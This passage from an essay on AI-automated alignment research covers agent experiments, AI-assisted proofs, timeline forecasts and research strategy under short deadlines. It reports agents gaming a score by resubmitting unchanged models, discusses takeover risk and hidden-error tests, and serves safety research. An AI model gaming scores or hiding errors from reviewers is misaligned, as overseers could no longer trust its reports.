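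Designing the evaluation would then be the longest remaining chain of serial work. Suppose a project needs a year to work out what to measure and four years of attempts to improve the measurement. If agents cut the four years to a week, the project still takes about a year, and adding agents will not make it much shorter. The year of design is the kind of conceptual work that Soares says is hard to divide.

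Wen and colleagues hope that agents can eventually shorten this part too. A general method for training a strong model with weak supervision could help train AI researchers on tasks that people judge poorly, including research planning. The plan depends on the methods transferring to new subjects, and the April results were weakest on transfer.

### Ten alignment failures

Four months later, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running the newer Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems instead of one, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small model, with about half an hour of training on one chip per attempt. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test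 the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The study compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average and had each published on at least one of the ten problems. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

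Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing its result. Each of the agents' winning methods was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead was luck. A fairer comparison would give the researchers the same 48 hours and the same feedback. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

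Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not help, as thirty runs that began this way did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, although varied starting points had mattered a great deal in April. This may be because the August agents first read a survey of earlier methods, which could already have pointed them to good ones. In a single trial without the survey, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4 per cent with it. In a single trial without the forum, they closed 17.1 per cent, compared with 23.3 per cent with it.

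Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the cheats became a reported method. They add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

They also tested a case closer to what AI companies would need. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best attempt closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is much better than the failed transfer in April, but the agent was optimising the same audit that produced the score, and the ten failures are only part of what Anthropic trains its models to avoid.

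Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow on harder problems. Some failures may appear only when an AI has worked on a task for days, so testing a fix would take long runs. If each trial takes three days and depends on the one before, thirty trials take three months. Faster thinking would save almost none of that time, and more copies of the AI researcher would help only with independent trials. Measures of what a model can do usually give quicker feedback, so Chen and colleagues worry that capabilities could improve faster than alignment.

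### What the proofs of 2026 compressed

Mathematics is a stronger test of whether AI can shorten a chain, because people had failed for decades to solve some of its problems. In early November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

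On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checkers for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument.

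The proof depended on a recent chain of results. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described a failed attempt at the same problem that still improved a related bound. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Alpöge's own timeline, which starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November with a more general version of the hypothesis. If the later steps needed the earlier ones, as the timeline suggests, the chain took six weeks. This does not show that AI compressed 167 years of work into six weeks, because few mathematicians spent those years on this route and much of the mathematics it uses is recent.

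An earlier project shows how fast AI can work when people have already worked out the steps. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had received £1 million to run a five-year project with the same aim. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says that the agents' work follows the early literature and "adds nothing". Because Wiles had already found the proof, the agents could plan a network of smaller theorems and work on many at once. Such a plan would have made a coordinator's job in Chai's simulation much easier.

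All three results had an exact target and a reliable check. An agent could make thousands of bad guesses without misleading anybody, because Lean would reject them. The results are strong evidence that AI can shorten a long search under those conditions, and some of the steps it shortened were sequential.

### Whether concepts come faster too

Soares's argument is about finding the right concepts, and a proof is not always a good measure of that. In September 2026, before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because they saw solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

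The Riemann proof fits their worry. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that nobody has read through its 17 million lines of Lean, and quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages if written out as ordinary mathematics. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something people can't share and learn from should not count as a proof at all. Lean leaves no real doubt that the theorem is true, but their objection matters for anyone who wants to build on the proof.

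Alpöge's account suggests that some of the work of forming concepts did speed up. He chose the general approach, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. A key step in the older argument had no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so he and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed a chain so long that Alpöge expected it to shock other mathematicians. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Proposing that chain took more than a search through known moves, though a human had set up the framing and Lean could check the result.

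Other people may also come to understand such proofs quickly. Scott Aaronson reported in November that human experts had gone through the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and understood it. Alpöge expects others to simplify the Riemann proof greatly, perhaps very soon. Tao has argued that mathematicians should now give more credit for understanding and simplifying proofs, and less for being first.

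A theory of alignment has an additional problem, because nobody has written down the theorem to prove. When Claude finished the Fermat proof, a program could confirm that the proof's final statement matched the accepted one, but there is no accepted statement of what makes an AI corrigible, let alone aligned. An agent could prove that a system satisfies a definition, and Lean could verify every line, even if the definition left out the behaviour people fear.

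Fast proofs still help theorists choose between definitions, because a bad definition often has consequences that nobody wants, and proofs can reveal them. If a theorist spends half their time working out what each proposed definition implies, an AI that did this instantly would double their speed. The theorist would spend the remaining time judging whether the consequences are acceptable and thinking of a better definition.

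Africa arrived at a similar figure in March 2026, expecting AI to make researchers about twice as productive at formalization, with no step change within 18 months. Africa expected routine execution to be almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months and strategic judgement to be the last thing AI takes over. Africa also thought that well-specified theoretical work might lag behind experiments by 6 to 12 months, but the proofs of the following autumn suggest that this was too cautious. Those proofs have less bearing on the formalization estimate, because mathematicians had formalized the problems long before.

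Africa listed developments that would overturn the factor of two. One is a better way to check claims about alignment, such as tools that quickly turn a proposed definition into predictions people can test. Another is that "research taste" may turn out to be a kind of search that people do by intuition and AI can also do. Wen and colleagues lean towards this view, arguing that a large and varied supply of ideas may matter more than taste. Their evidence comes from a problem with a score, where taste is easiest to replace.

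Africa concludes that senior researchers with good judgement become more valuable as execution gets easier. If so, AI could make some changes of agenda more harmful in the short run. When a theorist who can direct a hundred agents leaves an agenda, it loses their guidance of those agents. But agents record every failed experiment by default, as Wen and colleagues point out, so a successor would have much more information than the readers of Thurston's papers had.

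### Work that nobody can grade

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work by whether it raises a number. They evaluate normal science, in which he includes mathematics, through experiments and proofs. With conceptual research, they can do little except think about whether an argument is right, and he considers their record at this much weaker. He expects AI to help with conceptual research indirectly, by doing a huge amount of experimental work on how to evaluate it.

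Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) why this may go wrong even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. They focus on tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An important example is deciding whether good results on today's tests mean that a more capable successor will be safe. An AI trained on human approval for such tasks learns to produce work that people approve of, so its remaining mistakes tend to be ones people miss.

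Combining many results is another such task. Suppose ten AI-written papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20 per cent. Copies of one AI share their training and often their blind spots, so a thousand papers by them may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent papers would.

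In most sciences later work exposes such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't count on the same process, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anybody finds the mistake. They see two ways forward, both unsolved research problems. One is to train AI on easier tasks in the hope that its good performance carries over, and the other is to break hard judgements into parts that people can check.

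Human review of AI's work adds calendar time. An agenda of ten dependent steps might take people 25 years. If AI completed each step in a day, but reviewers needed two months to decide whether it was right before the next step could safely build on it, the agenda would take about 20 months, almost all of it review. That is still about 15 times as fast as people alone. Skipping the reviews would cut the time to ten days, but a mistake in the second step could then make the eight steps after it worthless.

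More reviewers would help only if they could split a single step between them. AI reviewers would be faster, but somebody has to establish that their judgement is reliable, and they may make the same errors as the AI that did the work.

### Organisations as the bottleneck

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle to faster alignment research, and that useful automated research depends on building the institutions to carry it out. It disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Because of that assumption, some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

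If the accounts of people familiar with the Superalignment team are right, a shortage of chips held the team back, and a more capable AI would not have fixed the shortage. Carlsmith warns that a company could have AI researchers as good as the best human ones and still fail because it gave them too little time or computing power.

Building an institution is partly sequential too. A company has to decide who may halt a training run before it can train people to make that decision well, and outsiders may trust the arrangement only after they have seen it work. AI could still speed up theory, but a company that waits for the critical period to set up its review process could spend much of the period doing so. The position paper may also underestimate capability, since the Riemann proof needed little new organisation. However, mathematics already had Lean and a community that trusted it.

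### What would show that conceptual work is faster

To settle the question, researchers would need to see an AI produce a concept that others find they need. Better scores on existing benchmarks would not be enough, because someone has already done the conceptual work of building them.

Researchers could first test AI on past work. Interpretability researchers took about two and a half years to get from superposition to graphs that trace a model's reasoning. Testers could give a model trained only on material from before 2022 the original puzzle about single neurons, and time how long it takes to find a usable method. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on completed research from after their training data end, where the answers are already known. However, models with older data are usually less capable, and the newest models have only a few months of later research to rediscover.

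A test on an open question would be more convincing. For example, researchers have not settled on a definition of a model's "persona". An AI could propose one and use it to predict how future models will behave after a given kind of training. If the predictions held, and research groups with no stake in the definition adopted it in their own work, that would be good evidence that AI had done the conceptual step. The time from question to adoption would show how much calendar time the AI had saved.

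Experiments could also separate the effect of running more copies of an agent from the effect of running one agent faster. One agent could work on a conceptual problem for ninety days while ninety agents worked on it for one day, using about the same amount of compute, and experts could compare the results without knowing which was which. If the single agent did much better, the problem would contain steps that have to be done in order, and more copies would be a poor substitute for time. Running the same agent on faster hardware would then show whether the ninety days shrink in proportion to the speedup.

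Finally, researchers need to know whether they can rely on work that AI produces quickly. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. If the second team regularly misses errors that undermine the papers' conclusions, AI may be producing alignment theory quickly, but people would still need to do the slow review before building on it.

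## What to do when the deadline may come first

A line of research that needs five more years is a poor choice for someone who expects powerful AI in three. If the work is useful only once finished, as a proof is, the researcher will have nothing usable at the deadline. Testing current models for dangerous behaviour would instead produce results every few months. The argument about serial time doesn't resolve this problem, because scarce calendar time is a reason to avoid work that won't finish.

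This comparison counts only the years of work remaining. Someone six years into an eight-year line has two years left, so a new line would have to pay off within about two years to compete. The same alarming news can therefore be a good reason for a beginner to leave a line but a bad one for a colleague who has nearly finished it.

Short timelines can also make the alternatives to long-horizon research more valuable. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, a newsletter post about career choices, gives two reasons. If powerful AI comes soon, few people will have prepared for it, so each contribution counts for more. People also know roughly which companies would build it and how, so they can target their work well, whereas long-horizon researchers have to guess at a situation that may be quite different.

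### How near the deadline may be

Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world and people could not stop them. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk for the next year alone at about 10 per cent.

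If there is a 50 per cent chance of a takeover within three years, and the risk is the same each year, the yearly risk is about 21 per cent. A two-year line of research then has a 63 per cent chance of finishing before a takeover, a four-year line 40 per cent, and a ten-year line 10 per cent. One of Soares's 25-year chunks has about 1 chance in 300. These figures may be too high, because powerful AI could make a line of research irrelevant without taking over.

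Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined it as an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November 2026, he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that within three years AI would start a runaway acceleration of AI research without needing many more chips, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If the risk of full automation is again spread evenly, a five-year line of research has a 78 per cent chance of finishing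 in time, compared with 31 per cent on Christiano's figure.

An expert panel surveyed in April and May gave a later date still. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's median as 2050 for AI that outdoes most professionals at non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that almost everybody, including the experts, had expected slower progress, which is a reason to discount such late dates. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on the economy or employment, so a wrong forecast about a benchmark does not show that the date for AI transforming society is equally wrong.

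### Leaving a line for AI researchers to finish

Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that half a theory is still useful, contrary to what the case for switching assumes. When AI can do alignment research, people will have to tell it what to work on, and they can only choose directions that somebody has already made clear. An unfinished agenda provides a definition, a record of where it fails and a list of open questions. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement of what matters. Nesov thinks this applies most to agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability and methods for controlling AI may have practical uses soon.

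If he is right, a line of research becomes useful long before its last step, perhaps as soon as somebody has stated the problem well. One commenter concluded that the most useful things to leave behind are a way to check proposed solutions and evidence about whether the approach can work. A theorist following this advice would tackle the hardest part first and leave the routine proofs for later.

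Another commenter objected that AIs doing research will work only on what their company's leaders choose, or on what the AIs choose if the leaders defer to them, so an agenda the leaders don't respect would make no progress. Someone replied that no company keeps its lead for long, so outsiders can use models nearly as good as the best to work on whatever they like. Others answered that companies may keep most of their computing power for their own research, or stop selling their best models once those models become dangerous.

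Later events partly support both sides. Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with an unreleased Anthropic model, so an outside group can get access to the best systems, but only if the company agrees. Money may be less of an obstacle, since Anthropic's agents cost little to run, though conceptual work might need much more computing power than those agents used, or hardly any.

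A critic of the post also worried that today's theories may point the wrong way, and that handing them to AI researchers would entrench bad ideas. The risk depends on what people hand over. A set of confident conclusions could mislead an AI as Palmer's ulcer study misled doctors, while a record of failed definitions and unresolved doubts would give it something to criticise. In Anthropic's August experiment, starting agents from people's ideas made little difference to their results. This suggests that such ideas neither help nor harm much when a program can score the answers, but Nesov's claim concerns problems that no program can score.

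The same critic guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Even if the guess is right, whether a theorist should leave depends on what they could do elsewhere. Suppose a year of theory that was once worth 10 units is now worth 1. A theorist who could produce 3 units in a year by testing models should move, but one who would need a year to learn the work might produce less than 1 in that time.

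The benefit Nesov describes also shrinks as more people join a line of research. The first person to write down an agenda gives AI researchers a direction they would otherwise lack, while the twentieth adds detail. His reply therefore supports putting one or two people on each of many lines more than putting a large team on one.

The most damaging objection is that the AI doing the research may not be trustworthy. If so, a well-written agenda won't help much, because the AI could develop it badly in ways that people miss. The same objection applies to many plans for a near deadline. Christiano doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Patel says the hope is that AIs will find the solution while AI progress is accelerating.

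### Whether human understanding adds or multiplies

Another reason to stay with a line of research is that people who understand a problem may get more out of AI. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two models. In the additive model, alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AIs do it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge AI researchers, so the output is people's understanding multiplied by the AIs' labour.

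Suppose a theorist has spent three years on a line of research, and AIs that can do research will arrive in two years. By then the theorist will have five years' understanding of the current line if they stay, or two years' understanding of an unrelated line if they switch. If AI then supplies 100 years of labour, the additive model gives totals of 105 for staying and 102 for switching, so switching makes little difference. The multiplicative model gives 500 and 200, so switching loses 60 per cent. It could still be right if the new line is more than two and a half times as important.

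Gietelink Oldenziel thinks the common remark that most safety work will happen at "crunch time", the last stretch before powerful AI, is based on the additive model. He prefers to prepare people for the multiplicative case, where he says what they learn today will be worth ten times as much by then. His figure is only illustrative, as is my figure of 100 years of AI labour.

The multiplicative model has some support from one commenter, who gets useful answers from language models only on subjects he almost understands already, because there he can tell when an answer misses the point. However, the agents in Anthropic's experiments needed little human expertise once they had a reliable score. The multiplicative model probably fits conceptual work better, since people have to judge the results themselves.

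Another commenter expected supervision to be the bottleneck only briefly. After that, the limit would be whether companies could safely use their more powerful models, so work on scalable oversight would help every line of research. Someone replied that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe well enough to know whether oversight has reduced it, and that measuring it would take basic scientific progress.

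One contributor to the discussion also suggested working on three kinds of problems before crunch time: those that people must solve to safely use AI systems as researchers, those that will be hard for AI to speed up (such as very conceptual work and policy), and those that a few years of effort could make easier to speed up. He put the Alignment Research Center's theory in the last group. Long theoretical research lines can fall into either of the last two groups, but a line that AI could finish in a week without preparation should wait.

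### Long work in the slower worlds

Nobody knows when the deadline will come, so a long line of research can still be valuable if powerful AI comes late. In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single year. His median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gave such AI only a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so writing one would keep most of its expected value. He had once thought it was too late to write another. He applies the same reasoning to foundational research.

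The reply is weaker if worlds where the most important decisions about AI come early matter more. Multiplier's post starts with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion of when those decisions might be made: 15 per cent before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–32, 20 per cent in 2033–36 and 40 per cent later. It then counts work as three times as effective in the earliest period and a third as effective in the last. After rescaling, the shares become 44, 24, 19 and 13 per cent.

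These figures show how valuable a long line of research must be to justify staying with it. Suppose near-term work helps with every decision from now on, while a long line helps only with decisions made after it is finished.

| Line finishes at the end of | Decisions still ahead | Decisions still ahead, after weighting | Value needed to match near-term work, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 85% | 56% | 1.8 times |
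| 2032 | 60% | 32% | 3.1 times |
| 2036 | 40% | 13% | 7.7 times |

A theorist who would finish in 2032 should stay with the theory if the result would be more than about three times as useful as the near-term work. That threshold is hard to meet if the theory is an optional improvement, but easy if alignment can't succeed without it. The table slightly undervalues long research projects relative to near-term work, because tests of current models go out of date.

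The result depends heavily on the weights, which the post's author says may be totally wrong. Without them, the theorist who finishes in 2032 needs a result only 1.7 times as useful. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the general preference for early worlds. Longer timelines give people more years to build up money, researchers and understanding. The note estimates that preventing a takeover would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because power would be less concentrated. Even so, it finds that people who can already work directly on takeover risk should probably focus on the near end of a two-to-ten-year range, and funders on the far end. It adds that people can't always postpone long-term work without a loss.

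### Gaining calendar time

People could also delay the deadline. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano says companies should stop working on better algorithms "right now", mainly because a rival could steal a powerful model or the methods for building it. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. Erdil, however, thinks it is too early to pause.

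A slowdown would help long lines of research most. If it halved the yearly rate of risk implied by Christiano's coin flip, a five-year line's chance of finishing would rise from 31 to 56 per cent, and a ten-year line's from 10 to 31 per cent. A two-year line's chance would rise by only 16 points, from 63 to 79 per cent.

Theorists could also leave research to campaign for a slowdown, much as MIRI did. That can be a good choice, but the extra years would help theory only if some theorists kept working, because otherwise nobody would be far enough into a line of research to benefit.

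Gietelink Oldenziel points out that a pause can't last indefinitely, so campaigners for one seem to assume that research will go faster in future, unless they expect a very long pause. Today's AI systems could provide some of that speed during a pause, but mainly on problems that people can already state and check. The conceptual work would be left to the theorists who stayed with it.

### What early work can do that late work cannot

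In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord's main reason for delaying research was that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone working on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or do something that others would have done anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 could be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

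Other kinds of work lose value if people put them off. A field that is heading in the wrong direction should correct its course early, because every further year in that direction is wasted, and so should a researcher who learns that a line of work is unsound. Skills learned early can be used for longer, and early recruits can find further recruits. Ord also discussed "serial depth", comparing deep research to a skyscraper whose builders have to finish each storey before starting the next. He was least certain about this reason for starting early. The examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how far ahead research would have to start.

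If a couple of years is typical of alignment too, a line of research started now could probably finish before the date by which Christiano gives the deadline even odds of having arrived. If Soares's 25 years is typical, only work that began long ago has much chance of finishing in time. In 2014 Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most specific research for later. Surveyed experts then expected roughly human-level AI around 2040. On Christiano's dates, the time for that specific research has arrived, and a new recruit has few years left to recruit others.

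Some work needs to start early because no amount of AI labour can make up for lost waiting time. One of Nesov's commenters gave the example of research on ageing, where AI may eventually analyse the data but people have to spend years collecting it first. The same holds for long-term studies of people who use AI.

### Choices for researchers, funders and laboratories

The table lists practical choices that follow from these arguments and from the evidence in earlier sections.

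| Choice | Who makes it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Set review dates and stopping conditions in advance | Researcher | Argument, from models with invented numbers |
| Move to a neighbouring agenda if possible | Researcher | Evidence from millions of papers in other sciences |
| Keep a written state of each line | Researcher | Argument, plus a few cases such as Thurston's |
| Keep a successor on each line | Funder | Argument, plus the survival of MIRI's agent foundations work |
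| Protect a few long lines | Funder | Some evidence from the HHMI study, without random assignment |
| Avoid everyone moving on the same news | All three | Argument, plus evidence that forecasts change quickly |
| Reserve computing power for long lines | Laboratory | Argument, plus disputed accounts of one team |

A researcher can write down a stopping condition when starting a line of research. For example, a theorist might decide to stop if no definition has handled two known counterexamples by next June. At each review, the theorist can also estimate how many more years the work needs and the chance that the deadline is at least that far away. It helps to make these estimates separately, since a new AI model usually changes only the second. A stopping condition agreed with a colleague is harder to ignore or loosen in a bad week.

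Forecasts in 2026 show why it helps to fix the dates. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described little further change. In November, the group moved its dates much earlier after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people were reconsidering their timelines because of that one report.

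Karthik Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings. On 22 November, 17 days after the report, he argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were changing their views too quickly. Anthropic staff had said in informal polls that AI made their work as much as 12 times faster, but he calculated that a survey at OpenAI implied a speedup of only about 1.3 times. He also thought that extra computing power for experiments explained much of Anthropic's acceleration. He may be wrong, but anyone who dropped an agenda in the first week after the report did so before he published these objections.

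Waiting a month uses up about 2 per cent of a four-year line of research, which is a small loss for a better decision. If Christiano's estimate of the risk over the next 6 to 12 months is right, a month is a much larger share of the time left. A researcher who takes his estimate seriously could shorten the review to a week or two and spend it writing up where the old line stands, which would be useful whatever they decided.

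Funders can protect long lines of research more easily than individual researchers can, because they can back several at once. Even Multiplier's weights, which favour worlds where the deadline comes early, put 32 per cent of the importance after 2032 and 13 per cent after 2036. A funder who accepted those weights would still have reason to spend something on work that produces results late, since the best opportunities for urgent work run out as funding for it grows.

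Long grants should have stopping conditions too, or they will keep funding lines of research that have failed. A funder could also stagger renewal dates, so that the grants don't all come up for decision in the same alarming month, and pay departing researchers for three months to write up their work. Paying a second person to learn a line of research costs more, but two people with separate grants are less likely to leave at the same time.

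A laboratory has more influence than either, since it decides what its AI researchers work on and who else can use its best models. It could ask outside theorists for open problems in a form that agents can start on, and offer those theorists access to unreleased models. Its managers could also decide in advance how much computing power these lines of research get, and what evidence would justify taking it away. OpenAI was reportedly vague about timing when it promised computing power to its Superalignment team. If a company named an amount for each quarter, its researchers could see whether it was keeping its promise while they still had time to take the work elsewhere.
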